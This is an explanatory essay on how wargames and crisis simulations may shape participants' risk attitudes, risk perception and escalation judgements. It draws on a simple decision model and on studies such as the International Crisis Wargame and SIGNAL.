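# How wargames and crisis simulations affect participants' attitudes to risk and escalation

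## What crisis exercises are and why their effect on players is disputed

A crisis exercise is an event in which people act as the leaders of a country, an army or some other body during an imagined emergency. Governments, armed forces, universities and research institutes run these exercises to train staff, test plans and study how people decide. The best-known kind is the wargame, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and those decisions shape what happens next. Players spend anything from an evening to several weeks choosing whether to threaten, attack, bargain or wait, and a few of them make the same decisions in their ordinary jobs. Practitioners and critics have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether the experience leaves players more willing to use force, more wary of it or much as they were.

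Prussian officers developed the modern wargame in the 1820s as a training device with maps, dice and rules. Between the world wars the US Navy played out a war with Japan so often that Admiral Chester Nimitz later said only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. Nuclear weapons led strategists at the RAND Corporation, at MIT and in the Pentagon to start putting senior civilians into imagined nuclear crises, with few rules and a lot of argument, according to an essay by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. By 1964 Averch and Lavin, in RAND's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, were already comparing escalation in games with escalation in real crises. Since 2022 a series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan has brought wargaming to American television, and newer games imagine crises that involve artificial intelligence.

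### One exercise, from briefing to debrief

One evening in April 2023, a bipartisan group of US lawmakers played one of these Taiwan games. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, organised the game, which simulated a Chinese invasion in 2027, according to Stephen Miles (2023) in The Hill's *We're all losers in Congress's war games with China*. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, opened by saying he hoped the game would impart "a sense of urgency". The lawmakers played advisers to the president and recommended diplomatic, economic and military responses, while think-tank staff played China. Everyone stood around a campaign map, and a facilitator decided the result of each move.

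Larger exercises have more elaborate versions of the same parts, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes. The scenario explains how the crisis arose. Organisers divide the players into cells, by convention blue for their own side and red for the opponent. Play proceeds in moves. In a game at Camp David that foreshadowed the Berlin crisis of 1961, the cells had four hours for each move and played for three days. After each move, the control team running the exercise decides the results, a task known as adjudication. They may rely on professional judgement, on fixed rules and data, or on rules that an umpire can overrule, and they may throw dice to add an element of luck. The players then receive the new situation and must continue from there.

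Adjudication matters because players learn from it whether force works. Adjudicators can use a rulebook to estimate how many ships a missile salvo sinks, but not how frightened a foreign cabinet will be. In the Sigma games, which the Pentagon ran on Vietnam in the 1960s, the control team decided how well bombing worked, what the American public thought of it and how Hanoi responded, so much of what players learned about coercion was what the control team already believed. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of research on wargaming, adds that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes push the game where they want it to go.

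The exercise ends with a debrief, a guided discussion in which players step out of role and examine what happened. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider the debrief essential for research because players use it to explain why they made their moves. It is also a good time for players to separate what the scenario writer invented from what might be true.

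### Kinds of exercise and what they are for

People use the word "wargame" loosely. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover Institution explainer, defines a wargame by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that follow from their choices. This definition excludes computer models of combat, field manoeuvres with real troops and brainstorming sessions. Schneider helped to write it, but in an interview for the Hoover Institution she concedes that it does not match what people have historically called wargames, and that she uses a broader one when collecting old games for an archive.

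A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, decide how to respond to a scenario. It need not have an opponent, and what happens next may not depend on the participants' decisions. This is a useful way to distinguish it from a wargame, though many people don't; Miles calls the Taiwan games "tabletop exercises". Classroom simulations take either form, with students as players, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine criticises how rarely university courses on national security use them. In a computer game, the software usually holds the rules and decides the results, so players may have no umpire to dispute and feel no pressure to impress colleagues. Virtual reality surrounds the player with the scene. Tecott thinks it is a promising way to make people behave in games more as they would in life, but political scientists have only recently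 started using it.

These differences limit what any single study can show. A person alone at a screen and a general arguing with other generals are under different pressures, so an effect on one may not appear in the other. A game's subject matter also limits what we can learn from it. An article in Lawfare warns analysts against reusing games about combat near Taiwan to explore how escalation might be controlled, because the political questions require different information. Games that language models play against each other give evidence about language models, as Panda and Reddie insist, and very little about people.

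Exercises also differ in purpose. Some teach officers or students by giving them practice in making decisions. Others are meant to answer a question, such as whether a plan would survive a competent enemy. In 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one of these as the main aim, and the UK Ministry of Defence still repeats the advice. Schneider adds a third purpose, persuasion. Conveners can pick players who will later have influence, hoping that a gripping experience will win them over to a policy. After the congressional game, Gallagher said it had revealed a need to "arm Taiwan to the teeth", while his committee was considering a multibillion-dollar military aid package for the island.

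A game's purpose matters because designers sometimes set out to change the players. Tecott observes that a teacher may want students to leave with a healthier fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear, and may design the game accordingly. If the students do leave more afraid, this shows that the design worked, but not that wargames in general make people cautious.

### What counts as escalation

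RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation. Germany escalated the First World War when it introduced gas warfare, but neither side seems to have seen the Allies' use of gas in response as a further escalation. Sides can also disagree about whether a step is escalatory. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, gives an example well suited to an exercise. A government disperses its nuclear-capable bombers so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them. It intends the step as defensive, but the opponent may see preparations for war, just as political leaders are trying to calm the crisis. Morgan and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation.

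Escalation is usually pictured as a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew one in 1965 with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* applies it to the war in Ukraine. Russia's massing of troops on the border corresponds to rungs 5 and 6 (a show of force and a significant mobilisation), the invasion of February 2022 to rung 12 (a large conventional war), and Moscow's later nuclear threats to about rung 16 (nuclear ultimatums). The fit is imperfect, since Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only on the day of the invasion. Kahn had warned that real crises would skip rungs and reorder them.

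Kahn wanted to show that a nuclear war might proceed by stages rather than in a single rush to disaster. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, finds almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons on Kahn's escalation ladder after their first use at rung 15. Someone who learns to see thirty stages may find more places to stop, but may equally come to regard a nuclear strike as one option on a long list. People disagree about the effect of crisis exercises for much the same reason.

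### The rival claims

Critics hold that play makes force seem familiar and its consequences slight, so that players become readier to escalate. Miles, president of the campaign group Win Without War, says that nobody dies in a game, and that lawmakers can talk about weapons, act tough and imagine victory without ever having to explain to a mother why her son is not coming home. At worst, he argues, a game may convince policymakers that they have to act first. The sociologist Irving Horowitz attacked the nuclear strategists in similar terms in 1963, saying that they lived in a world of "nightmarish intellectual 'play'".

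Someone who has ordered a simulated strike several times has also rehearsed the reasons for ordering one. The scenario may also settle in advance the question that would hold a real leader back. Schneider points out that most recent Taiwan games ask players how the United States should defend the island and leave no room to debate whether it should.

Defenders reply that play makes consequences vivid, and that players become more cautious as a result. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady 2011), written by two game designers, gives the fullest account of why games might affect players so strongly. Unlike a reader of a novel, who watches things happen to other people, a player has chosen what happened, must answer for it in front of colleagues, and still feels some of the emotion afterwards. The outcomes are often grim. The think-tank games of 2022 produced heavy casualties on all sides,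 no quick victory and a danger of nuclear war. A 2004 US Air Force wargame led to *Dangerous Thresholds* after it escalated out of control, surprising players and controllers alike, and the general who had sponsored it recommended a study of how to manage the risk. The game made the institution more careful, but nobody measured whether it had the same effect on the players.

Perla and McGrady, however, make a weaker claim than the defenders need. They argue that a game makes people more open to absorbing whatever it contains, "for good or ill". Their cautionary example is Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001 in which former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack. The scenario assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider far too high. The experience was still vivid for Nunn, who afterwards told Congress of "simulated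 shock, stress, and horror". By the same reasoning, a game that understated the effects of a nuclear strike would probably teach complacency just as effectively.

The two claims can both be true. A player may be appalled by a simulated missile exchange and still conclude that threats usually work. The claims can also concern different moments, and much of the argument confuses these. In-game behaviour is what a participant chooses while playing, while carry-over is a change in attitude, belief or behaviour that lasts after the exercise has ended. Perla and McGrady note that the attitude that "it's only a game" lets people act in ways they would avoid in real life, so aggressive play is poor evidence of lasting aggressiveness. A player who acts recklessly and loses a simulated city may well be more cautious afterwards.

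Even a plain statement made after a game can be hard to classify. A critic would take Gallagher's call to "arm Taiwan to the teeth" as a sign that the game had made him more warlike. Gallagher himself says that games show how damaging a war would be and so lead states to build up their defences to deter one. His statement fits both claims, so deciding between them would require knowing what he thought before the game, and whether it changed how much danger he saw or only how much he was willing to accept.

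Play may also change little. The best-known case is the Sigma series of Vietnam wargames. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the lesson of the first game, in 1962, was that American troops, once introduced, "will be there for some time". The players in 1964 included the Air Force chief of staff, the director of the CIA and the president's national security adviser, and the games predicted a long, expensive war in which gradually increasing force would fail to defeat the Viet Cong. Yet Schneider says in her interview that the senior players ignored the results and went on to advocate the policies that had failed in the game.

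Sigma is rather weak evidence about whether games change players' beliefs, because an official may leave a game shaken and still see no alternative policy that he could defend to the president. It does show that a detailed and accurate game can fail to change what a government does, even when the right people take part. Players may also leave more convinced of what they already believed. Ashley Hinson, a Republican from Iowa, said that the congressional game had "reaffirmed what we already know" about Xi Jinping's intentions, although Schneider notes that it contained no new information about them.

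### Why it matters who plays

Students are easy to recruit, officers play as part of their training, and serving officials are hard to get. If all three groups responded alike, researchers could use whichever was easiest to recruit. Schneider's experience offers some support for the idea that they do. She has run long series of crisis games, one of them with 580 players, and finds that Americans of every sort open in much the same way, by gathering intelligence, trying something covert and playing for time. She says expertise matters in technical or tactical games, but matters less the more a game is about grand strategy.

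But she also reports that military officers in South America were more likely than NATO players to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early in the same game, and she suspects that the NATO players had absorbed fifty years of talk about nuclear stability. In games at RAND in the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). Players evidently bring their professional habits to the game. These findings concern how people play, and two groups that play alike may still change their attitudes by different amounts, since a student may have no settled view of nuclear deterrence while a colonel has spent twenty years forming one.

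A change in the attitudes of serving officials would matter most, but they are the hardest group to observe. Anderson, who held senior policy posts in the Pentagon from 2018 to 2020, says that most civilian leaders in national security seldom or never take part in high-level simulations because they always have other work waiting. A colonel or someone more junior often plays their part. Congress has tried to correct this in a small way through the defence act for 2022, which requires the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to join the annual nuclear deterrence exercises for a decade.

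## Risk attitude, risk perception and escalation judgement

An official may leave one of these exercises more willing to recommend a strike than before because she now expects the enemy to give way. Or her expectations may be unchanged, but she minds the danger less or no longer thinks of a strike as something her country doesn't do. Her recommendation would sound the same in each case, so anyone who records only the recommendation won't know how the exercise changed her thinking.

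Risk attitude is how much danger a person accepts for a given gain when the probabilities are fixed. Risk perception is how likely and how bad she believes an outcome to be. Escalation judgement is narrower, covering when a particular step against a particular opponent is justified and how that opponent will respond. Predicting the response is a kind of risk perception, while deciding whether the step is justified depends on her risk attitude, what she thinks is at stake and what she thinks is permissible. A player can therefore change her mind about blockades without becoming more willing to take risks in general.

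Researchers who see only people's choices can easily mistake a change in risk perception for a change in risk attitude. Economists have traditionally inferred attitudes from choices, so a person who prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 counts as risk-averse. In this approach, "risk attitude" describes only the shape of the person's utility function u, the curve that relates amounts of money to how much the person values them. The usual measure is −u″/u′, which compares how sharply the curve bends with how steeply it rises. In *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), Weber and Milliman instead asked people which option they thought was riskier and then checked whether they chose it.

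In one of their experiments, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times. Their preferences changed when the trains offered losses of travelling time instead of gains. An economist would ordinarily read this as a change in their taste for risk, but they had also changed their minds about which train was riskier, and most of them had the same attitude to perceived risk throughout. Investors in a simulated stock market likewise picked different stocks when they were losing money, and rated the risks of the same stocks differently. If people tend to call whatever they have picked the safer option, attitudes will look steadier in such studies than they are. Even so, the experiments are a good reason to suspect first that a wargame has changed someone's beliefs about the risks, rather than their taste for risk, when it alters their choices.

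Weber and Milliman add that better information can correct a misjudged risk, but a changed appetite for risk calls for work on people's emotional responses. If a control team has made the enemy back down too easily, it can say so in the debrief, but that would do little for a player who has come to enjoy brinkmanship.

### A rule for when to escalate

A simple model makes the difference exact. A player can escalate or hold back. Holding back preserves the status quo, which counts as 0. If she escalates, the opponent backs down with probability p and her side gains G; otherwise her side loses L. Many people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion, so the model multiplies L by a weight λ (lambda). Escalating is worthwhile when

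pG − (1 − p)λL > 0,

which rearranges to

p > λL / (G + λL).

Let G be 10, L 45 and λ 2. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.90. A player who puts the chance of the opponent backing down at 0.85 holds back, although she thinks success very likely, because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain. If she then plays a game in which the opponent backs down, and her estimate rises to 0.92, she escalates. Suppose instead that her estimate stays at 0.85 but the game makes her less averse to losses, so that λ falls to 1. The threshold drops to 45/55, about 0.82, and she also escalates. Either change, in her estimate or in her aversion to losses, leads her to the same choice. The table adds two more ways for her to reach it.

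| What the game changed | p | G | L | λ | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 10 | 45 | 2 | 0.90 | Hold back |
| She thinks the opponent likelier to back down | 0.92 | 10 | 45 | 2 | 0.90 | Escalate |
| She minds losses less | 0.85 | 10 | 45 | 1 | 0.82 | Escalate |
| She thinks a clash would do less damage | 0.85 | 10 | 25 | 2 | 0.83 | Escalate |
| She values the prize more | 0.85 | 20 | 45 | 2 | 0.82 | Escalate |

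A smaller L, like a higher p, is a change in risk perception, because perception includes how bad an outcome would be. It is also the change that researchers can most easily confuse with a new risk attitude, because λ and L enter the rule only as a product, and halving either lowers the threshold by the same amount. A player's decisions alone, however often she repeats the same scenario, cannot show whether she has come to mind losses less or to think war less destructive. To tell which has changed, the researcher has to ask her how much damage she expects, or stipulate it.

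A weight of 2 is a fair assumption for an average person. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Any weight in that range keeps the threshold in the example within a percentage point of 0.90.

Individuals vary far more than that. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and laboratory volunteers, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss averse. A loss-tolerant player with a λ of 0.8 would have escalated at 0.78 both before and after the game. The weight a person gives to losing modest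 sums of money may also be a poor guide to the weight she would give to losing a city.

Early nuclear strategists analysed threats in this way. Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) set out coercion as a table of payoffs in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the refusal or punishes it. He observed that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. The value of p in the rule above reflects this difficulty, since an opponent who suspects a bluff is less likely to back down.

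Estimating p therefore means judging the opponent's resolve. Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues varied what people knew about a country in a dispute, such as its military strength, its stake in the outcome, whether it had stood firm in an earlier crisis and whether it had mobilised troops. They ran similar experiments with 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, whose assessments closely matched the public's. This suggests that students can stand in for officials in studies of how people judge an opponent.

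### Options that a norm rules out

Some people skip this calculation because a norm rules out an option whatever the odds. For example, a player may refuse to consider using nuclear weapons first. A game could change how she decides without changing p or λ, if she heard colleagues discuss a nuclear strike as an ordinary option and started comparing it with the others.

A norm can also discourage escalation without ruling it out. Suppose that breaking it brings the player a penalty K, in guilt or disgrace, however the crisis turns out. The threshold becomes (λL + K)/(G + λL). In the example, it rises to 0.95 if K is 5. If K is 10, it rises to 1, so no degree of optimism will make her escalate, and she looks exactly like someone with an absolute prohibition. But if G rises to 30 with K still at 10, the threshold falls to 100/120, about 0.83, and she escalates at a belief of 0.85.

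*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports an experiment with 2,957 American adults that tested how firm the norm against using nuclear weapons is by raising the stakes. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win, and chose between continuing it and launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. In most versions, the strike would prevent all further American military deaths but kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Without a strike, projected American military deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000. Opponents of nuclear weapons were more accepting of their use when this figure was higher, so at least some of them treated the norm as a strong reason against a strike that enough American deaths could outweigh. However, each respondent saw only one figure for American deaths, so the result compares different groups, and every group may have included people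 who would oppose a strike whatever the figure.

The respondents later chose again, this time with the ground war and both strikes presented side by side. People appalled by a strike that kills thousands may come to support it as the lesser evil when the alternative kills millions. This should concern anyone who gives players several strike options to choose from, because a norm may weaken even if nobody argues against it.

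Norms may also govern support for ordinary interventions. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the local population's consent to an intervention affects American support for it. It uses the results to dispute a large literature which holds that Americans support wars that look winnable with few losses.

### Aggression, hawkishness and confidence

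A player who escalates does not necessarily like risk, though people often use "aggressive", "hawkish" and "overconfident" as if they meant that. Aggression is a wish to hurt the opponent, which in the rule makes escalation more rewarding even for a player with no taste for danger. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* includes a measure of punitiveness built from eight questions, among them whether respondents favoured the death penalty, believed in Hell and agreed that some people deserve to suffer. Each answer predicted support for the nuclear strike. The strike was the option that spared American troops, so a vengeful respondent who hated risk could still choose it. The measure may partly reflect party loyalty, since it classed 68 per cent of Republicans as highly punitive and 8 per cent of Democrats.

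Hawkishness is a general preference for force over other policy tools. A hawk may think that threats usually work, or that the stakes are high, and still be cautious by temperament. In *Risk Tolerance and Support for Potential Military Interventions*, Eckles and Schaffner found a similar combination in a 2008 survey of 1,000 American adults about sending US troops to Darfur as part of a multinational force to stop the genocide there. Their statistical model predicted more support for intervention among people with little tolerance for risk than among the risk-tolerant.

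In a survey by Eckles and Schaffner, a randomly chosen group first read a short reminder that policies always involve some risk. Among the least risk-tolerant respondents who took a position, 53 per cent of those who read the reminder supported intervention, against 68 per cent of those who did not. Support did not clearly drop among the other respondents. Eckles and Schaffner measured risk tolerance later in the survey and found that the reminder had no detectable effect on it. The reminder presumably lowered support just by making cautious people think about danger, and a briefing at the start of a wargame could easily do the same.

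Confidence is a belief about success, so it raises p. Weber and Milliman cite research in which entrepreneurs were more optimistic about risks than other managers, but no fonder of them. Studies of leaders can confuse optimism with fondness for risk. *Presidential Risk Propensity and Intervention in Interstate Conflicts* reports that between 1946 and 2001, US presidents with an internal locus of control, who saw events as the result of their own actions, were more likely to intervene in conflicts. The study treats this trait as a measure of willingness to take risks. But a president who believes he controls events will also expect his interventions to work, so he may intervene often even if he dislikes risk as much as anyone.

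Confidence can also mean being sure of one's own estimate. The rule gives the same result for two players who both estimate p at 0.85, even if one of them is guessing and so has more reason to wait for better intelligence.

### Three hard cases

A player assigned the role of a hard-line general may escalate because the role demands it. She is applying the general's estimates and indifference to loss, and her own may not have changed. Researchers can find out only by asking her out of role. If she has come to believe that real generals think this way, her risk perception has changed, possibly in a cautious direction, because having felt how hard it is for such a general to back down, she may expect real opponents to do so less often.

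Another player becomes more afraid of war and therefore favours striking first. The rule applies only when holding back is safe, so it does not cover her. Suppose that if she waits, the enemy will strike with probability q. Her side loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if it absorbs the enemy's strike, and nothing if there is peace. She strikes when 60λ < 100λq, or q > 0.6. The weight λ cancels out because every bad outcome is a loss and she weights all losses equally. If the game raises her estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.7, she strikes only because her perception has changed. If she instead comes to believe during the game that any war would be 50% worse, the losses become 90 and 150 and the threshold stays at 0.6.

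A general dread of war does not change this player's choice, while a fear of being hit first pushes her towards attack. A dislike of uncertainty can do the same, since a first strike replaces a gamble with a smaller but certain loss. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, based on a 1960 talk, analyses this kind of standoff, in which each superpower either strikes or waits. For wargame research, this means that "the players left more frightened" and "the players left less likely to escalate" are separate findings.

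The third player takes more risks in diplomacy. She offers to pull back her forces before the opponent has promised anything, knowing that he may exploit the offer. Her appetite for risk may well have grown, but she is de-escalating. It is therefore useful to compare a player's willingness to make threats with her willingness to make risky concessions, since a lower λ should increase both. If a game makes her readier only to threaten, it has more likely changed her view of what threats achieve, or of what is acceptable, than her λ.

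### Which questions separate the routes

Researchers can detect a change in belief by asking players, before and after the game, how likely the opponent is to back down after a given step and how much damage would follow if he did not. The player whose belief rose to 0.92 would answer differently after the game, while the player whose λ fell to 1 would still say 0.85. These answers measure belief imperfectly, because a player who already wants to strike may overstate the chance that the opponent will back down.

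When the odds are fixed, a change in people's choices reveals a change in their preferences. Bell, Engel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk preferences in future military leaders* that a choice depends on both perceptions and preferences, so estimating one means fixing the other. They asked more than 1,000 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to pick a route for a convoy of 60 soldiers. On one route, 40 would certainly die. On the other, there was a 33 per cent chance that all would survive and a 67 per cent chance that all would die. Thirty-six per cent of the cadets chose the second route. The expected death toll is almost the same on both, so the choice mostly reflects a cadet's attitude to risk.

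Questions of this type can detect changes in risk attitude. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* draws on a survey of more than 5,000 young Kenyans that was interrupted by the country's post-election violence. The share who were extremely risk-averse in hypothetical lotteries was more than 80 per cent higher immediately after the crisis than before it. Kibris and Uler, however, found effects in both directions. Men became more risk tolerant the more they had been exposed to an environment of armed conflict, but traumatic first-hand experience of violence made them extremely risk-averse. If real violence can make people more or less willing to take risks, there is little reason to assume that simulated violence has only one effect.

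To detect a change in norms, a researcher can ask players which options they would refuse even if success were certain, which removes any reason for refusing that depends on the odds. Raising the gain as well shows whether a player's refusal is absolute or whether a large enough gain would change it, though some people will not believe that a nuclear strike is certain to succeed.

### How far general risk attitudes predict foreign-policy choices

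Evidence suggests that a standard test of risk attitude, given before and after a game, is a poor guide to how a player's conduct in a crisis would change. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of measures of risk preference, using data from more than half a million people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Between different types of measure, such as self-ratings and lottery tasks, the correlation was about 0.1 or less.

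The behavioural tasks are also noisy. Their reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged only 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. But noise was not the main reason the measures disagreed. They agreed better when they were of the same type or concerned the same area of life.

The West Point cadets are closer to the people who play wargames, but their answers were no more consistent. Their convoy decisions had a correlation of 0.004 with their choices in a lottery for money and 0.07 with their self-rated willingness to take risks, both too small to be useful. Bell and colleagues also posed a dilemma about a disease outbreak with almost the same arithmetic as the convoy, and answers to the two correlated negatively, at −0.16. Each cadet read one dilemma in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths,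 so the wording may have mattered more than any settled attitude to risk. An exercise designer who describes a strike as saving 20 soldiers instead of losing 40 could produce a similar swing in the same players' decisions.

General traits may still matter in combination with circumstances. Kertzer measured people's dispositions outside politics, varied the situation they faced in a military intervention, and found that resolve depended on both together. His *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017), an experiment on public support for interventions, concludes that attitudes to risk and time help to explain why some people give more weight than others to particular burdens of war. If one player worries most about casualties and another about a long war, a game that dwells on casualties could make the first more cautious and leave the second unchanged. A test that averages the two would then show only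 a small effect.

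## Whether people take more risks inside an exercise than they would outside it

The complaint that nobody dies in a game is usually a moral one, but it also raises doubts about games as evidence. If people take more risks when nothing real is at stake, players will escalate more readily than they would in office, and anyone who treats their decisions as a forecast will expect too many wars.

The lack of real consequences in a game doesn't necessarily make players more likely to escalate, because it applies to backing down as well as to fighting. A prime minister who gives up a province may lose office, a risk that a player doesn't face. If the lack of consequences makes people more willing to take risks, it should also make some of them more willing to make concessions. The argument that games encourage escalation therefore also has to assume that players are inclined to fight and that only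 fear of the consequences stops them.

### What players stand to lose

No one dies in a wargame, but most games simulate the consequences of players' decisions. The opponent retaliates, the control team announces the casualties, and the player has to carry on from there. Some research games leave out even these simulated consequences, so they are a good place to look for recklessness.

In the International Crisis Wargame, a 580-player series that Schneider ran with two colleagues, nobody played the enemy or ruled on the results of a team's plan. *Wargames as Data*, a 2023 discussion of the compromises that designers make, describes the consequences of players' actions in the series as "muted or lost". Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) explain in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that they chose this design so that they could compare teams directly.

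They ran the game in eleven settings, including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and divided the players into 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power, and chose which members would fill roles such as head of state and minister of defence. In the first scenario, "Other State", a neighbour of equal strength, stirs up a revolt in a border region, claims the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose its actions from a list of sixteen. The two scenarios took about three hours in total, and players knew that their actions in the first would not affect the second.

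No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, although a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of teams launched air attacks and 81 per cent went on nuclear alert, but only 37 per cent invaded Other State in return and only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. These players had been invaded and would have faced no penalty for a nuclear strike, even in the game, so their restraint suggests that consequences are not the only thing that holds people back.

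Teams may have been reckless in other choices. Schneider and her colleagues randomly assigned teams a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit let a team break into Other State's nuclear command network and prevent a nuclear launch. Teams with the vulnerability were told that Other State had the same access to their network. In the second scenario, teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons 21 per cent of the time, and teams with both did so 11 per cent of the time. No team without the exploit used them.

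In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. The handouts had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, with the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players were more confident in the exploit than worried about the vulnerability. Some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders, or machines, the authority to launch nuclear weapons so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. The lack of consequences in the game may well have influenced these choices, because no umpire could tell a team that its exploit had failed or that a junior officer had launched by mistake.

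### Whether unreal stakes make people reckless

Research in virtual reality suggests that people can hold back from hurting a victim they know is not real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* describes a new version of the 1960s studies in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers. This time the stranger was a computer-generated woman, and the participants knew it. Their skin and heart activity still showed stress. Two of them later admitted to emphasising the correct answers while reading the questions aloud, to save her from a shock.

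Vividness seems to have made a difference. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reports that six of the 23 participants who saw and heard the woman throughout stopped before giving all the shocks, while none of the 11 who communicated with her by text stopped. The groups were small, and if the two conditions had been equivalent, all six refusals would have fallen in the larger group by chance about one time in thirteen. Still, the result suggests that how a game presents consequences may matter as much as the fact that they aren't real. A player who reads on a slip of paper that two million people have died is in a position closer to that of the participants who used text.

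People give a similar answer when asked directly. In *Using virtual reality to understand gun owner decision-making*, ten people went through simulated crimes, including shoplifting and armed robbery, and only one said they would have acted differently in real life. As one participant acknowledged, people are not very good judges of what they would do in a robbery they have never witnessed. The same doubt applies to what former players at MIT reported about their own risk-taking.

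A better test would be to remove the danger partway through a game and see whether players changed their behaviour. SIGNAL, an online game for three players, comes close to this. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) describes how the players run imaginary countries on a map of hexagons and score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons, while the third, Orange, has only conventional ones. Each round, players place tokens and face-down cards to signal what they might do, sometimes as a bluff, and then decide which cards to play. A high-yield nuclear card permanently destroys six hexagons. Players have asked each other for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and have made and broken alliances.

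The game lasts five rounds and everyone knows it, so a player who launches in the last round need not fear retaliation. Reddie and Goldblum worried that this would distort their results, so they analysed 425 games both with and without the final round. Converted into percentages, their regression coefficients imply that somebody used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games, and in about 63 per cent before the last round. If every game ran its full length, about 26 per cent of the games that were still non-nuclear became nuclear in the last round, compared with an average of about 22 per cent in each earlier round.

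The rise in nuclear use in SIGNAL's last round was small, given that players could then strike without retaliation. It may understate the effect of impunity, because the games that had stayed non-nuclear for four rounds presumably had the most peaceful players. It also concerns only simulated retaliation, since players were never in real danger. But if players generally wanted to strike and held back only because they feared the response, nuclear use should have risen much more in the last round.

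### Reputation, colleagues and immersion

Defenders of wargames reply that players have something real at stake. Their colleagues are watching, and some of them will later decide whom to promote. A long exercise can also absorb people so thoroughly that they stop treating it as make-believe. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Schneider and colleagues quote, recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real".

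The Cold War records lend this reply some support. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified accounts of wargames in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. Pauly finds that the officials decided against launching nuclear attacks because they wanted to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, and thought conventional weapons would be more effective. Retaliation in a game kills nobody, so officials who held back for fear of it were reasoning much as they would have to in office.

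However, this evidence also suggests that participants may show more restraint in a game than they would outside it. An official may avoid arguing for a nuclear strike in front of colleagues because he worries that they will think him unstable, even if he would recommend one in a real war. It is hard to tell from the archives how much each reason mattered because, as *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya et al., 2022) points out, organisers almost never repeated a game with the same scenario and starting conditions.

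Teammates can also restrain a player more directly. One participant in the International Crisis Wargame reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". Another team overruled a player who proposed using a cyberattack to disable Other State's ability to retaliate and then overwhelming it with nuclear weapons. These are anecdotes, and Schneider and her colleagues do not say how many such disputes there were, but they show that a player who pushed for a nuclear strike could face consequences from teammates.

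SIGNAL's online players were anonymous and communicated through a chat window. Letchford and colleagues see some advantage in this, because anonymous players need not behave as others expect someone from their organisation to behave. They also acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the professional policymakers of a seminar game. The defenders would predict more frequent nuclear use in these conditions. But SIGNAL also rewards players for outscoring their opponents, which could produce the same result even without anonymity.

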